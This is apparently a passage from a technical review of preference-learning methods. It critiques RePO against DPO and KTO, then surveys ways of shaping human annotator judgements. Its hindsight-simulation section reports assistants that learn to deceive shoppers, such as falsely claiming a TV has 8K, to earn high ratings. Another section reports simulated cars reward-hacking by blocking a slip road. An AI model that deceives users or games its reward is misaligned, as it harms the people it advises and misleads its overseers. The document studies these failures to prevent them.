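RePO builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO's starting point is a model that should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The objective is the expected reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $q$ and a reply $o$, the best policy under this objective is

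$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{r(q,o)/\alpha}}{Z(q)}$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(q,o) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} + \alpha \log Z(q)$$

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as DPO's key insight, because it expresses the reward purely in terms of policies. The last term is the same for every reply to a given question, so it cancels in a comparison. The developer can then put the log-probability ratio into the usual logistic formula and train the model directly, with no separate reward model:

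$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid q)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $o^+$ is the preferred reply and $o^-$ is the rejected one. Suppose training has made the preferred reply 1.5 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected reply half as likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is only 53%, so training keeps raising the preferred reply's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, and the model moves further from its starting point.

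### Adding the behaviour policy

Kim and colleagues extend this to a solution with several steps. Let $q_{<t}$ be the question and the steps before step $t$, and let $o_t$ be the next step. The value functions now include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The same algebra as before gives

$$Q^*(q_{<t},o_t) - V^*(q_{<t}) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(o_t \mid q_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q_{<t})}$$

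This is DPO's ratio for a single step. It assumes that the optimal policy writes the rest of the solution. RePO instead assumes that the rest comes from the behaviour policy $\mu$, the model that wrote the solution.

Suppose the writer later has to choose between two lines, worth 1.39 points and 0. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and $\alpha$ is 1. The optimal policy chooses the better line 80% of the time and has a value of 0.92 after the penalty. A writer who chooses evenly incurs no penalty but earns 0.69 on average. The loss is about 0.22 and equals the KL divergence of the writer's probabilities from the optimal ones.

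The same holds at every later step. Adding up these losses gives the total cost of letting the behaviour policy continue, $\alpha \bar D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\bar D$ is the discounted sum of KL divergences that PPL also uses. Subtracting it gives RePO's score for a step:

$$Q^\mu(q_{<t},o_t) - V^*(q_{<t}) = \alpha\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(o_t \mid q_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q_{<t})} - \bar D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*; q_{<t}, o_t)\right]$$

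A step scores well if the optimal policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does, and if the policy that wrote it then continues much as the optimal policy would. The only change from PPL's formula is the reference policy in the first term.

That change partly solves the earlier problem that blunders add almost no regret when the solver has no limits. A solver tied to a reference model can't recover from a blunder as easily. The table shows the optimal value of a prefix when a correct answer earns 1 point and there is no discounting.

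| Reference model's success rate from the prefix | Value with $\alpha = 1$ | Value with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Value with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.70 | 1 |

A blunder that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% adds no regret without the penalty, but adds 0.54 points with $\alpha = 1$. "Optimal" therefore means the best compromise between reward and staying close to a particular model, so the size of the regret depends on that model and on $\alpha$.

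Kim and colleagues list as another advantage that regret is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping, and which therefore share an optimal policy. Methods that learn a reward need a convention to choose among these functions, such as subtracting the average reward of a group of answers, or giving "I don't know" a reward of zero. Regret's invariance to shaping would help with prefixes, where shaping can change the score. It offers little over DPO on finished answers to the same question, because the shaping terms cancel there too when there is no discounting.

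### What the estimator computes

Like PPL, RePO avoids an exact calculation of $\bar D$ by looking ahead within the stored data. Kim and colleagues treat the rest of the recorded solution as a single sample of how the behaviour policy would continue. For step $t$ of a solution with $T$ steps, the estimated score is

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q_{<t})} + \frac{\alpha}{T-t} \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \left[\log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid q_{<k}) - \log \mu(o_k \mid q_{<k})\right]$$

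The training loss adds up these scores for each solution and compares the preferred solution's total with the rejected one's. In practice, each token counts as a step, and the developer has to save the probability the behaviour policy gave each token when it wrote the solution. The estimator drops the discount factor and averages over the remaining tokens, so a long remainder doesn't count for more than a short one.

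The calculation therefore uses the rest of the solution as written, although the theory describes a reader who forecasts how an unfinished argument will continue. If nobody has written the rest, the sum can cover only the tokens in the prefix, and the last token has no continuation term.

If the behaviour policy is unknown, Kim and colleagues use a variant called RePO_det. As PPL does when there is no record of the behaviour policy, this variant assumes the writer was certain to produce exactly the tokens it did. The probability $\mu$ is then 1 everywhere, so its logarithm is 0, and the second term becomes the average log-probability that the model in training gives to the remaining tokens. Developers can use RePO_det on existing datasets, including ones written by models that divide text into tokens differently.

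The two variants are more similar than they appear because, as in PPL, the behaviour policy's probabilities change only how much weight each pair gets in training. A pair gets 12% of full weight if its preferred solution already leads by 2 points, and 88% if it trails by 2 points.

Both variants weight tokens differently from DPO. A token's log-probability appears once in its own term and again in the continuation term of every token before it. Counting these appearances in the published loss gives the following weights for a solution of 200 tokens.

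| Token | Weight in DPO | Weight in RePO and RePO_det |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| 100th | 1 | 1.7 |
| 180th | 1 | 3.3 |
| Last | 1 | 6.9 |

In effect, RePO is DPO with more weight on the end of each solution and a different rule for how strongly each pair affects the model. Kim and colleagues say on their poster that RePO reduces to DPO when the behaviour policy is the model in training. This is true of the exact formula, but with the estimator only the two methods' scores are equal at that point, and the next update still gives later tokens more weight.

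This emphasis clearly helps in mathematics, because the final answer comes at the end. But it can also give the most weight to the wrong tokens. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a solution to a problem about a baseball player's average wrongly assumes early on that the season lasts 13 weeks, then makes no further logical errors. The tokens containing the mistake get little more than the minimum weight, while the last line, which follows correctly from the mistake, gets the most.

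### Results on chat

Kim and colleagues sampled 16,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had four Qwen models answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including truthfulness and instruction following. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one. No person labelled these pairs, although Kim and colleagues refer to "human-annotated preference datasets" in the abstract on the conference website.

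They then trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with each method. The main comparison methods were DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization). KTO learns from answers individually marked as good or bad and draws on psychological research on gains and losses, but it has no term for the continuation.

The tests also used language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's, here corrected for length. Arena-Hard also reports a win rate, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

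| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (GPT-4.1 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DPO | 23.90% | 23.4% | 6.00 |
| 1.7B, KTO | 34.73% | 30.4% | 6.92 |
| 1.7B, RePO | 36.61% | 27.1% | 6.88 |
| 1.7B, RePO_det | 34.95% | 26.6% | 6.89 |
| 4B, DPO | 32.89% | 44.5% | 6.79 |
| 4B, KTO | 52.31% | 63.9% | 8.22 |
| 4B, RePO | 55.08% | 60.1% | 8.09 |
| 4B, RePO_det | 51.66% | 59.9% | 8.18 |

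RePO beat DPO by a wide margin in every comparison. It beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard with both models. KTO gained nearly as much over DPO without modelling any continuation, so RePO's gain over DPO is poor evidence that modelling the continuation helped.

### Results on mathematics

For mathematics, Kim and colleagues took questions from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each question, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. Each training pair contains a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question. The main text reports about 69,000 pairs in total, but the appendix reports about 63,000. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

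| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | MATH500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DPO | 77.33 | 53.44 | 52.80 | 32.50 | 16.91 |
| 1.7B, KTO | 79.68 | 54.42 | 56.60 | 35.00 | 17.28 |
| 1.7B, RePO | 80.52 | 54.50 | 57.40 | 30.00 | 20.59 |
| 4B, untrained | 78.77 | 61.20 | 64.20 | 32.50 | 19.90 |
| 4B, DPO | 87.87 | 56.66 | 57.80 | 35.00 | 27.21 |
| 4B, KTO | 90.83 | 67.38 | 67.60 | 55.00 | 25.74 |
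| 4B, RePO | 90.60 | 65.54 | 66.20 | 42.50 | 22.43 |

With the larger model, RePO scored lower than KTO on all five tests, though only slightly on GSM8K. DPO also scored higher than RePO on Minerva with the larger model and on AMC23 with the smaller one, so Kim and colleagues' claim that RePO "consistently outperforms DPO and its variants" is too strong.

They repeated the tests with five random seeds, letting the models sample their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. KTO still led on MATH with the larger model, at 66.69% against 63.82%, with standard deviations below half a point. With the smaller model, KTO also moved ahead on MATH, while RePO kept a clear lead on Minerva. The seeds changed only how the models sampled answers, so the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

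RePO_det did about as well as RePO on these tests. It also worked on models from other families, which were trained on Qwen's solutions. Llama 3.1 8B Base solved 62.17% of GSM8K after training with RePO_det, compared with 44.50% with DPO and 61.56% with KTO. On the instruction-tuned version of that model, RePO_det raised the MATH score from 42.22% to 46.46%, the best result of any method tested, but lowered the GSM8K score from 81.96% to 80.44%.

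### Unequal tuning

In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues searched for good training settings only for RePO and RePO_det. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for these two methods and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every other method. Kim and colleagues say they kept settings largely uniform to isolate the effect of the objective, but the tenfold difference in learning rate mixes that effect with the effect of the learning rate.

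DPO is sensitive to such choices. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and the coefficient that Kim and colleagues call $\alpha$. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. That gap was larger than the improvement from DPO itself, and the worst combinations made the model worse. The best settings also changed with the size of the model and the training data.

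In the table above, DPO lowered the larger model's score on MATH from 61.20% to 56.66%, so the DPO baseline looks badly tuned. But Mahadik and colleagues used different data and started from a model that could already follow instructions, so we can't tell from their figures how much better DPO would have done here with better tuning.

Careful tuning has nearly eliminated differences between methods in other studies. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO with two variants and found average scores within 0.05 points of each other at their best settings, though the variants did better across a range of settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that ten versions of LoRA came within 0.84 percentage points of one another once each had a suitable learning rate. Kim and colleagues used LoRA to train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

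The chat comparison is fairer because every method used the same learning rate. But Kim and colleagues did most of the tuning on the smaller model and reused the settings for the larger one. The shared learning rate was also the highest they list, so a higher one might have suited some methods better.

None of this explains away RePO's defeats by KTO in mathematics, since KTO used the lower, untuned rate too.

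### The masking test

Kim and colleagues argue that RePO has a human-like bias against unfinished reasoning built in, whereas DPO has to learn that bias from data. For their masking test, they added 31,500 pairs to the original 63,000. Each new pair ranks a correct solution above a copy with the last 16 to 80 tokens removed, which cuts off the answer.

With the extra pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.55% to 77.71% for the smaller model, while RePO's stayed near 80%. However, the main results give a figure other than 72.55% for DPO without the extra pairs.

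| Model and test | DPO, masking test | DPO, main results | DPO with cut solutions | RePO | RePO with cut solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 72.55 | 77.33 | 77.71 | 80.52 | 80.29 |
| 1.7B, MATH | 52.14 | 53.44 | 53.52 | 54.50 | 55.26 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 85.22 | 87.87 | 88.63 | 90.60 | 90.98 |
| 4B, MATH | 63.70 | 56.66 | 64.46 | 65.54 | 65.46 |

When measured from the main results, DPO's gain on GSM8K is 0.38 points instead of 5.16 for the smaller model, and 0.76 instead of 3.41 for the larger one. On MATH, the larger model's gain is 7.80 points instead of 0.76.

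Kim and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy in the appendices, and they repeat both sets of figures on their project page without comment. In the five-seed test, DPO scored 76.09% on GSM8K with the smaller model and 56.31% on MATH with the larger one. Both scores are closer to the main results, although the sampling method was different.

The two DPO columns probably come from separately trained models. Kim and colleagues say that their models always chose the most likely token except in the five-seed test, so a single model should get nearly the same score each time. If the models were trained separately, DPO's score can change by five to seven points between training runs or settings, which is as large as the effect the test was meant to measure.

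Even taken at face value, the result has a simpler explanation than a human-like bias. A full solution and its cut version are identical up to the cut, so under DPO everything before the cut cancels, and the pair only trains the model to make the last 16 to 80 tokens of a correct solution more likely. DPO may improve just because it gets this extra training in finishing correct solutions. The extra training should help RePO less, because RePO already emphasises the ending. In a solution of 200 tokens, the last 16 carry 18% of the total weight under RePO and 8% under DPO.

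Kim and colleagues also found that the cut solutions brought DPO's scores for individual tokens closer to RePO's. Both explanations predict that.

Kim and colleagues' mathematical argument for the bias fails because a sign in the proof is reversed. They tried to prove that the last step of a correct solution has no more regret than an average earlier step, provided that the behaviour policy is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference policy.

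A small example shows that it can be false. Suppose the behaviour policy is already optimal, and at an early step it chooses the right method 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy. The expected regret of that step is $-0.37\alpha$. Regret can be negative here because the penalty lowers the value against which regret is measured. If both policies are certain of the final answer once the working is done, the last step has a regret of 0, which is higher than at the early step.

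### Reward and regret on finished answers

The training pairs in Kim and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish maximising reward from minimising regret, although the researchers present the experiments as a comparison of the two. Each pair consists of two finished answers to the same question, and for such pairs partial return and regret against an optimal policy make the same predictions. DPO's log-probability ratio is an advantage under the optimal policy, so a developer can interpret DPO as a regret method without changing any code.

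Knox makes a similar argument in a talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*. He suggests that ordinary fine-tuning works well because it already suits annotators who judge by regret. He adds that the interpretation would start to matter if a segment contained several replies, because a partial-return model with a discount factor of zero would ignore every reply after the first.

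The difference between RePO and DPO is therefore the behaviour-policy term. Cho and colleagues introduced that term mainly because a learner can mistake a difference between agents for randomness in the environment. Kim and colleagues concede that this confusion doesn't arise in deterministic text and justify the term by psychology instead. But their experiments contain no annotators whose psychology could matter. The mathematics labels depend only on whether the final answer was right, so they would be the same however people judge unfinished work.

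The results weakly suggest that recording the behaviour policy is useful when the data come from several models. On the chat data, written by four models, RePO beat RePO_det on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.7 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger one, but there was almost no difference on the other chat tests. On the mathematics data, written by one model, neither method was consistently ahead.

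A limited literature search found no replication or published criticism of RePO. A useful replication would tune every method equally and include a version of DPO that gives later tokens the same extra weight but doesn't use the behaviour policy. If that version matched RePO, the emphasis on endings would explain the gains. Testing the claim about people would need a different dataset, with pairs of unfinished solutions labelled by annotators who haven't seen how they end.

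## Changing what annotators see and are asked

RePO changes the training formula to fit an assumption about how people judge. Developers can instead keep a simple formula and collect labels that fit it. They can steer annotators towards judging according to the formula, choose sequences that don't require annotators to imagine what comes next, or show annotators a simulated continuation. Several studies of these methods had human participants, but none of the participants judged unfinished reasoning.

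### Steering people towards a formula

The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* mostly used the delivery task described earlier. The researchers taught every subject the rewards, then tried to change how subjects used those rewards to choose between segments. They displayed each segment's score, trained subjects to calculate it, or reworded the question.

The table shows how often people chose the segment with the better score. The first figure in each pair is for the control group, and the second is for the group that the researchers steered towards that score.

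| Intervention | Subjects per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then the same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the first experiment, everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each segment's partial return next to it, and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these figures, but about three quarters of their choices agreed with the figure they saw. Developers couldn't copy this in practice, because calculating the figures requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

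Training avoids that drawback once annotators reach the real task. Subjects learned to work out either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments in the same order as regret does when they start in the same state. They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and then judged 50 more without feedback. The question was also changed to ask directly which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, so the results combine the effects of training and wording.

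People found the regret rule more natural than the partial-return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 on average, while those trained on partial return rated theirs at 4.2. Labels from the partial-return group fit the partial-return formula better, but partly because people applied a rule they often thought was wrong.

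#### Training for one task and judging another

In real annotation work, nobody can teach annotators the exact rewards of the task in advance. So the researchers trained people on the delivery task, then asked them to judge a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth through asteroid fields. Training on partial return carried over to the new task, but training on regret didn't.

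The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Subjects trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return and rated themselves worse at the calculation. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, near the "very easy" end. The control group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time, so training also had less room to help.

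The test was easier than real annotation in one respect, because the researchers taught subjects the spaceship game's rewards before asking for judgements. Training also took time. Subjects earned 7.50 dollars in the training study and 3.75 in the study that only changed the question, which at 15 dollars an hour implies about 30 minutes and 15 minutes.

#### What a different question can do

The easiest intervention is to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a statistically significant amount, but asking about decision-making made no clear difference.

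The researchers also reworded the question in the version of the task with tunnels, where regret and the change in expected return differ. With ten people per group, neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended formula. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret instead. So developers can't assume a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

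The statistical tests compared hundreds of answers, but these came from only nine or ten people per group. If individual match rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a standard error of about 7 points. The 10-point effect of asking about immediate outcomes could then be due to chance. The much larger effects of displaying scores, or of training people on partial return, are less likely to be.

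Exclusions make these results somewhat less certain. The researchers removed 33 of 60 subjects from the first rewording experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of 11 people trained on regret. This filtered the controls more heavily, which may have hidden part of the benefit of training.

Even so, the results suggest that how much people consider future prospects depends partly on the question they are asked. In all four control groups in the table, choices matched regret more often than partial return, so people seem to look ahead by default. Asking about immediate outcomes appears to weaken this habit without removing it. In the first rewording experiment, people still tended to prefer segments that improved the van's prospects, whichever question they answered. Christiano and colleagues'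 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip may also have only partly stopped people from looking ahead.

#### Labels that fit but don't teach enough

Labels that fit the formula better usually produced better reward functions. Training people on partial return for the delivery task was an exception, because the resulting reward functions often led to poor driving. The researchers had chosen most segments at random, and few of them ended early at the destination. The original delivery study found that segments that end early help to determine the constant that partial-return labels otherwise leave unknown.

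Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results. Developers therefore need to choose informative pairs even when annotators follow the formula.

### Leaving nothing to imagine

Comparing segments that end in the same state removes the annotator's forecast from the comparison and can speed up learning. If two vans reach the same corner by different routes, one costing 3 dollars and the other 4, the 3-dollar route is better whatever the annotator expects to happen next.

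Developers can easily find these pairs on a small grid, but two clips of a walking robot will rarely end in exactly the same position, and two different prefixes of a solution never end in the same state. An approximation might work in mathematics, where two prefixes can both arrive at the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. A person could continue in the same way after either prefix, but a language model might not, because the earlier text still affects what it writes.

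#### Comparing complete trajectories

Another option is to show annotators the whole sequence. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this to correct reward functions that people have written badly. In one of their tasks, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed learn to block a motorway slip road, because traffic already on the motorway then moves faster. Their method collects preferences between trajectories from the agent trained on the faulty reward and trajectories from a safer reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward.

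A program generated these preferences from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided labelling short segments by partial return because the delivery study had found that people don't judge that way. Labelling by regret would have been more realistic but required too much computation. They instead compared whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state, so partial return gives the same ranking as the change in expected return. This makes the simulated labels easier to defend, but doesn't show that people can compare long trajectories accurately.

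The trajectories in their four tasks range from 100 to 5,760 steps. At 10 steps a second, an annotator would need about 19 minutes to watch a pair of the longest. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked fast enough to compare nearly 300 pairs of short clips in that time.

Judging a complete trajectory also reveals little about where it went wrong. Suppose a 20-step solution loses a comparison because of one bad step. The label lowers the solution's total score but doesn't identify the bad step. Finding one step among 20 can take five yes-or-no answers, even if the questions are perfectly chosen. An annotator who marks the first error provides the same information in one answer.

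Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this problem made their results noisier. Their training loss reduces the problem by making assumptions about where the faulty reward function went wrong. If that function ranks a pair correctly, the loss keeps the corrections to both trajectories small. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the rejected trajectory's reward over raising the preferred one's. This works best when the original reward function set rewards too high. On their tasks, the method consistently did as well as or better than the alternatives, including learning a reward function from scratch.

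When chance is involved, annotators who see the outcome may also reward a lucky result.

### Showing a simulated future

The consequences of a response sometimes appear long after the annotator has to judge it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which shows evaluators simulated consequences before asking for a judgement.

Their main argument is that a system can benefit from shaping an evaluator's expectations. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A shopping assistant can tell the truth, or falsely claim that one set has 8K and leave the customer 90% confident of being satisfied.

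| Assistant's answer | What the customer expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No set has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| One set has 8K | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |

If customers rate the assistant straight after the conversation, training favours the lie. If they rate it after learning what they bought, training favours the truth. Liang and colleagues express the difference with two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

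Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features each television has, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is the benefit the customer can expect in that state, given what they will do. In the first formula, the customer's belief $b$, which the assistant can influence, determines which states seem likely. The second formula uses a simulator's belief $P^W$ instead. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant can't use it to raise the simulator's estimate of the outcome.

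The evaluator also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that after $N$ steps of hindsight, the unseen future can change the difference between two scores by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem covers hindsight that is too short, but not hindsight that is wrong.

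#### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models (open-weight language models from Meta) to advise customers. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of each purchase and judged which of two assistants was better. The training data for each advice task contained 10,000 of these comparisons and no human labels.

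In one experiment, an assistant trained on immediate feedback got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18.

The simulated judge's preference matched the majority's in all ten shopping scenarios used to check it against people, with 30 participants in each. This is encouraging but imprecise, since a judge that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of matching all ten.

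#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people on Prolific to try the trained assistants. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
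|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people couldn't tell which assistant was misleading them. After they learned the outcomes, their ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point. The same people were rating the same conversations, so their earlier ratings must have depended partly on what they expected to receive. Learning that the assistant had misled them may also have lowered their ratings, whatever they thought of the product.

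This is stronger evidence about written advice than the driving experiments provide, but each conversation had already finished, and only its consequences were unknown. The study also used just ten scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so its many participants reacted to only a few examples of each assistant's behaviour.

#### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still removes the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. To test a weaker simulator, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. In the experiment described above, the simulated customers' average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than −0.71.

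The argument has a gap, because an assistant that can't change the simulator's errors can still steer customers towards products the simulator overvalues. Suppose one television is truly worth 0.6 and the simulator values it correctly, while another is worth 0.2 but the simulator values it at 0.8. Training will reward the assistant for recommending the second. The shopping test gives little idea of how serious this could be, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting the effects of medical or career advice would be much harder.

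Accurate hindsight can also be incomplete. To judge how good a decision was, people need to know about the alternatives as well as the outcome. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and didn't know the prices. The assistant recommended a suitable model for 950 dollars, as if it were the only one, and didn't mention another that cost 770. After buying it, the customer learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper model had them too.

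For unfinished reasoning, the simulator could be a language model that completes each solution several times before the annotator judges it. The annotator would no longer have to guess how the solution ends, but the label would depend on which model wrote the completions, as a rollout label does.

### An example form for unfinished reasoning

A single preference combines several judgements that developers may want to keep apart. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting separate sets of labels for different formulas, such as partial return and regret, because the two sets together contain more information than either alone. In its example, labels based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

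Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) have already trained one model on both people's choices and their reasons, in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. For each of 350 pairs of robot journeys, people chose the better journey and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One part of the network learned to predict the choice and another the reasons, each with its own loss.

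Adding the learned human reward to the task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This comparison measures the effect of the whole human reward, including the preferences, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed.

The form below is an untested illustration of the same idea applied to a reasoning prefix. The problem is to find the probability of drawing two balls of different colours, without replacement, from a bag of three red and five blue balls. The solution so far correctly counts 56 ordered draws, of which 15 are red then blue. The next step is "So 15 of the 56 draws have different colours", which omits the 15 draws that are blue then red.

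| Question | Example answer | What the answer could train |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step valid, given the problem and the earlier steps? | No | A model that finds errors |
| Who do you assume will continue the solution? | The model that wrote it, in one attempt | Nothing alone, but it identifies whose success the next two answers describe |
| How likely was that solver to succeed before this step? | 80% | A value model |
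| How likely is it to succeed after this step? | 20% | A value model and, with the previous answer, a progress reward of −0.6 |

The validity answer could train a process reward model with the usual cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no labels. The value model would take both the prefix and the named solver as input. If it predicts a success rate $v$ and the annotator states a probability $p$, its loss could be

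$$-\left[p \log v + (1-p)\log(1-v)\right]$$

which is lowest when $v = p$. If annotators disagree about the same prefix and solver, the best prediction is their average.

Developers could use the difference between the last two answers to reward progress, as in Setlur and colleagues' method. Adding up the success rates themselves would again reward padding. Developers who need preference pairs for a method such as DPO could rank two prefixes for the same problem by the annotators' final answers, provided both annotators named the same solver.

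Suppose a second annotator also marks the step as invalid, but assumes that a stronger model will continue and check its work. This annotator might estimate success rates of 95% before the step and 85% after it. The separate answers show that the two annotators agree about the error but are forecasting for different solvers.

The form would take longer to complete than a single comparison, and annotators may not know whose continuation they had in mind until someone asks. Noticing an error could also make them too pessimistic about whether the solver can recover from it. An experiment could tell each annotator which solver to imagine and vary the order of the questions.

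In mathematics, researchers could then check the forecasts by having the named solver complete each prefix many times. If annotators give a group of prefixes a 20% chance of success, about one completion in five should succeed. Where such checks are possible, rollout labels may be cheaper than asking people. Human forecasts would be more useful where no program can check the result, but their accuracy would be harder to measure there.
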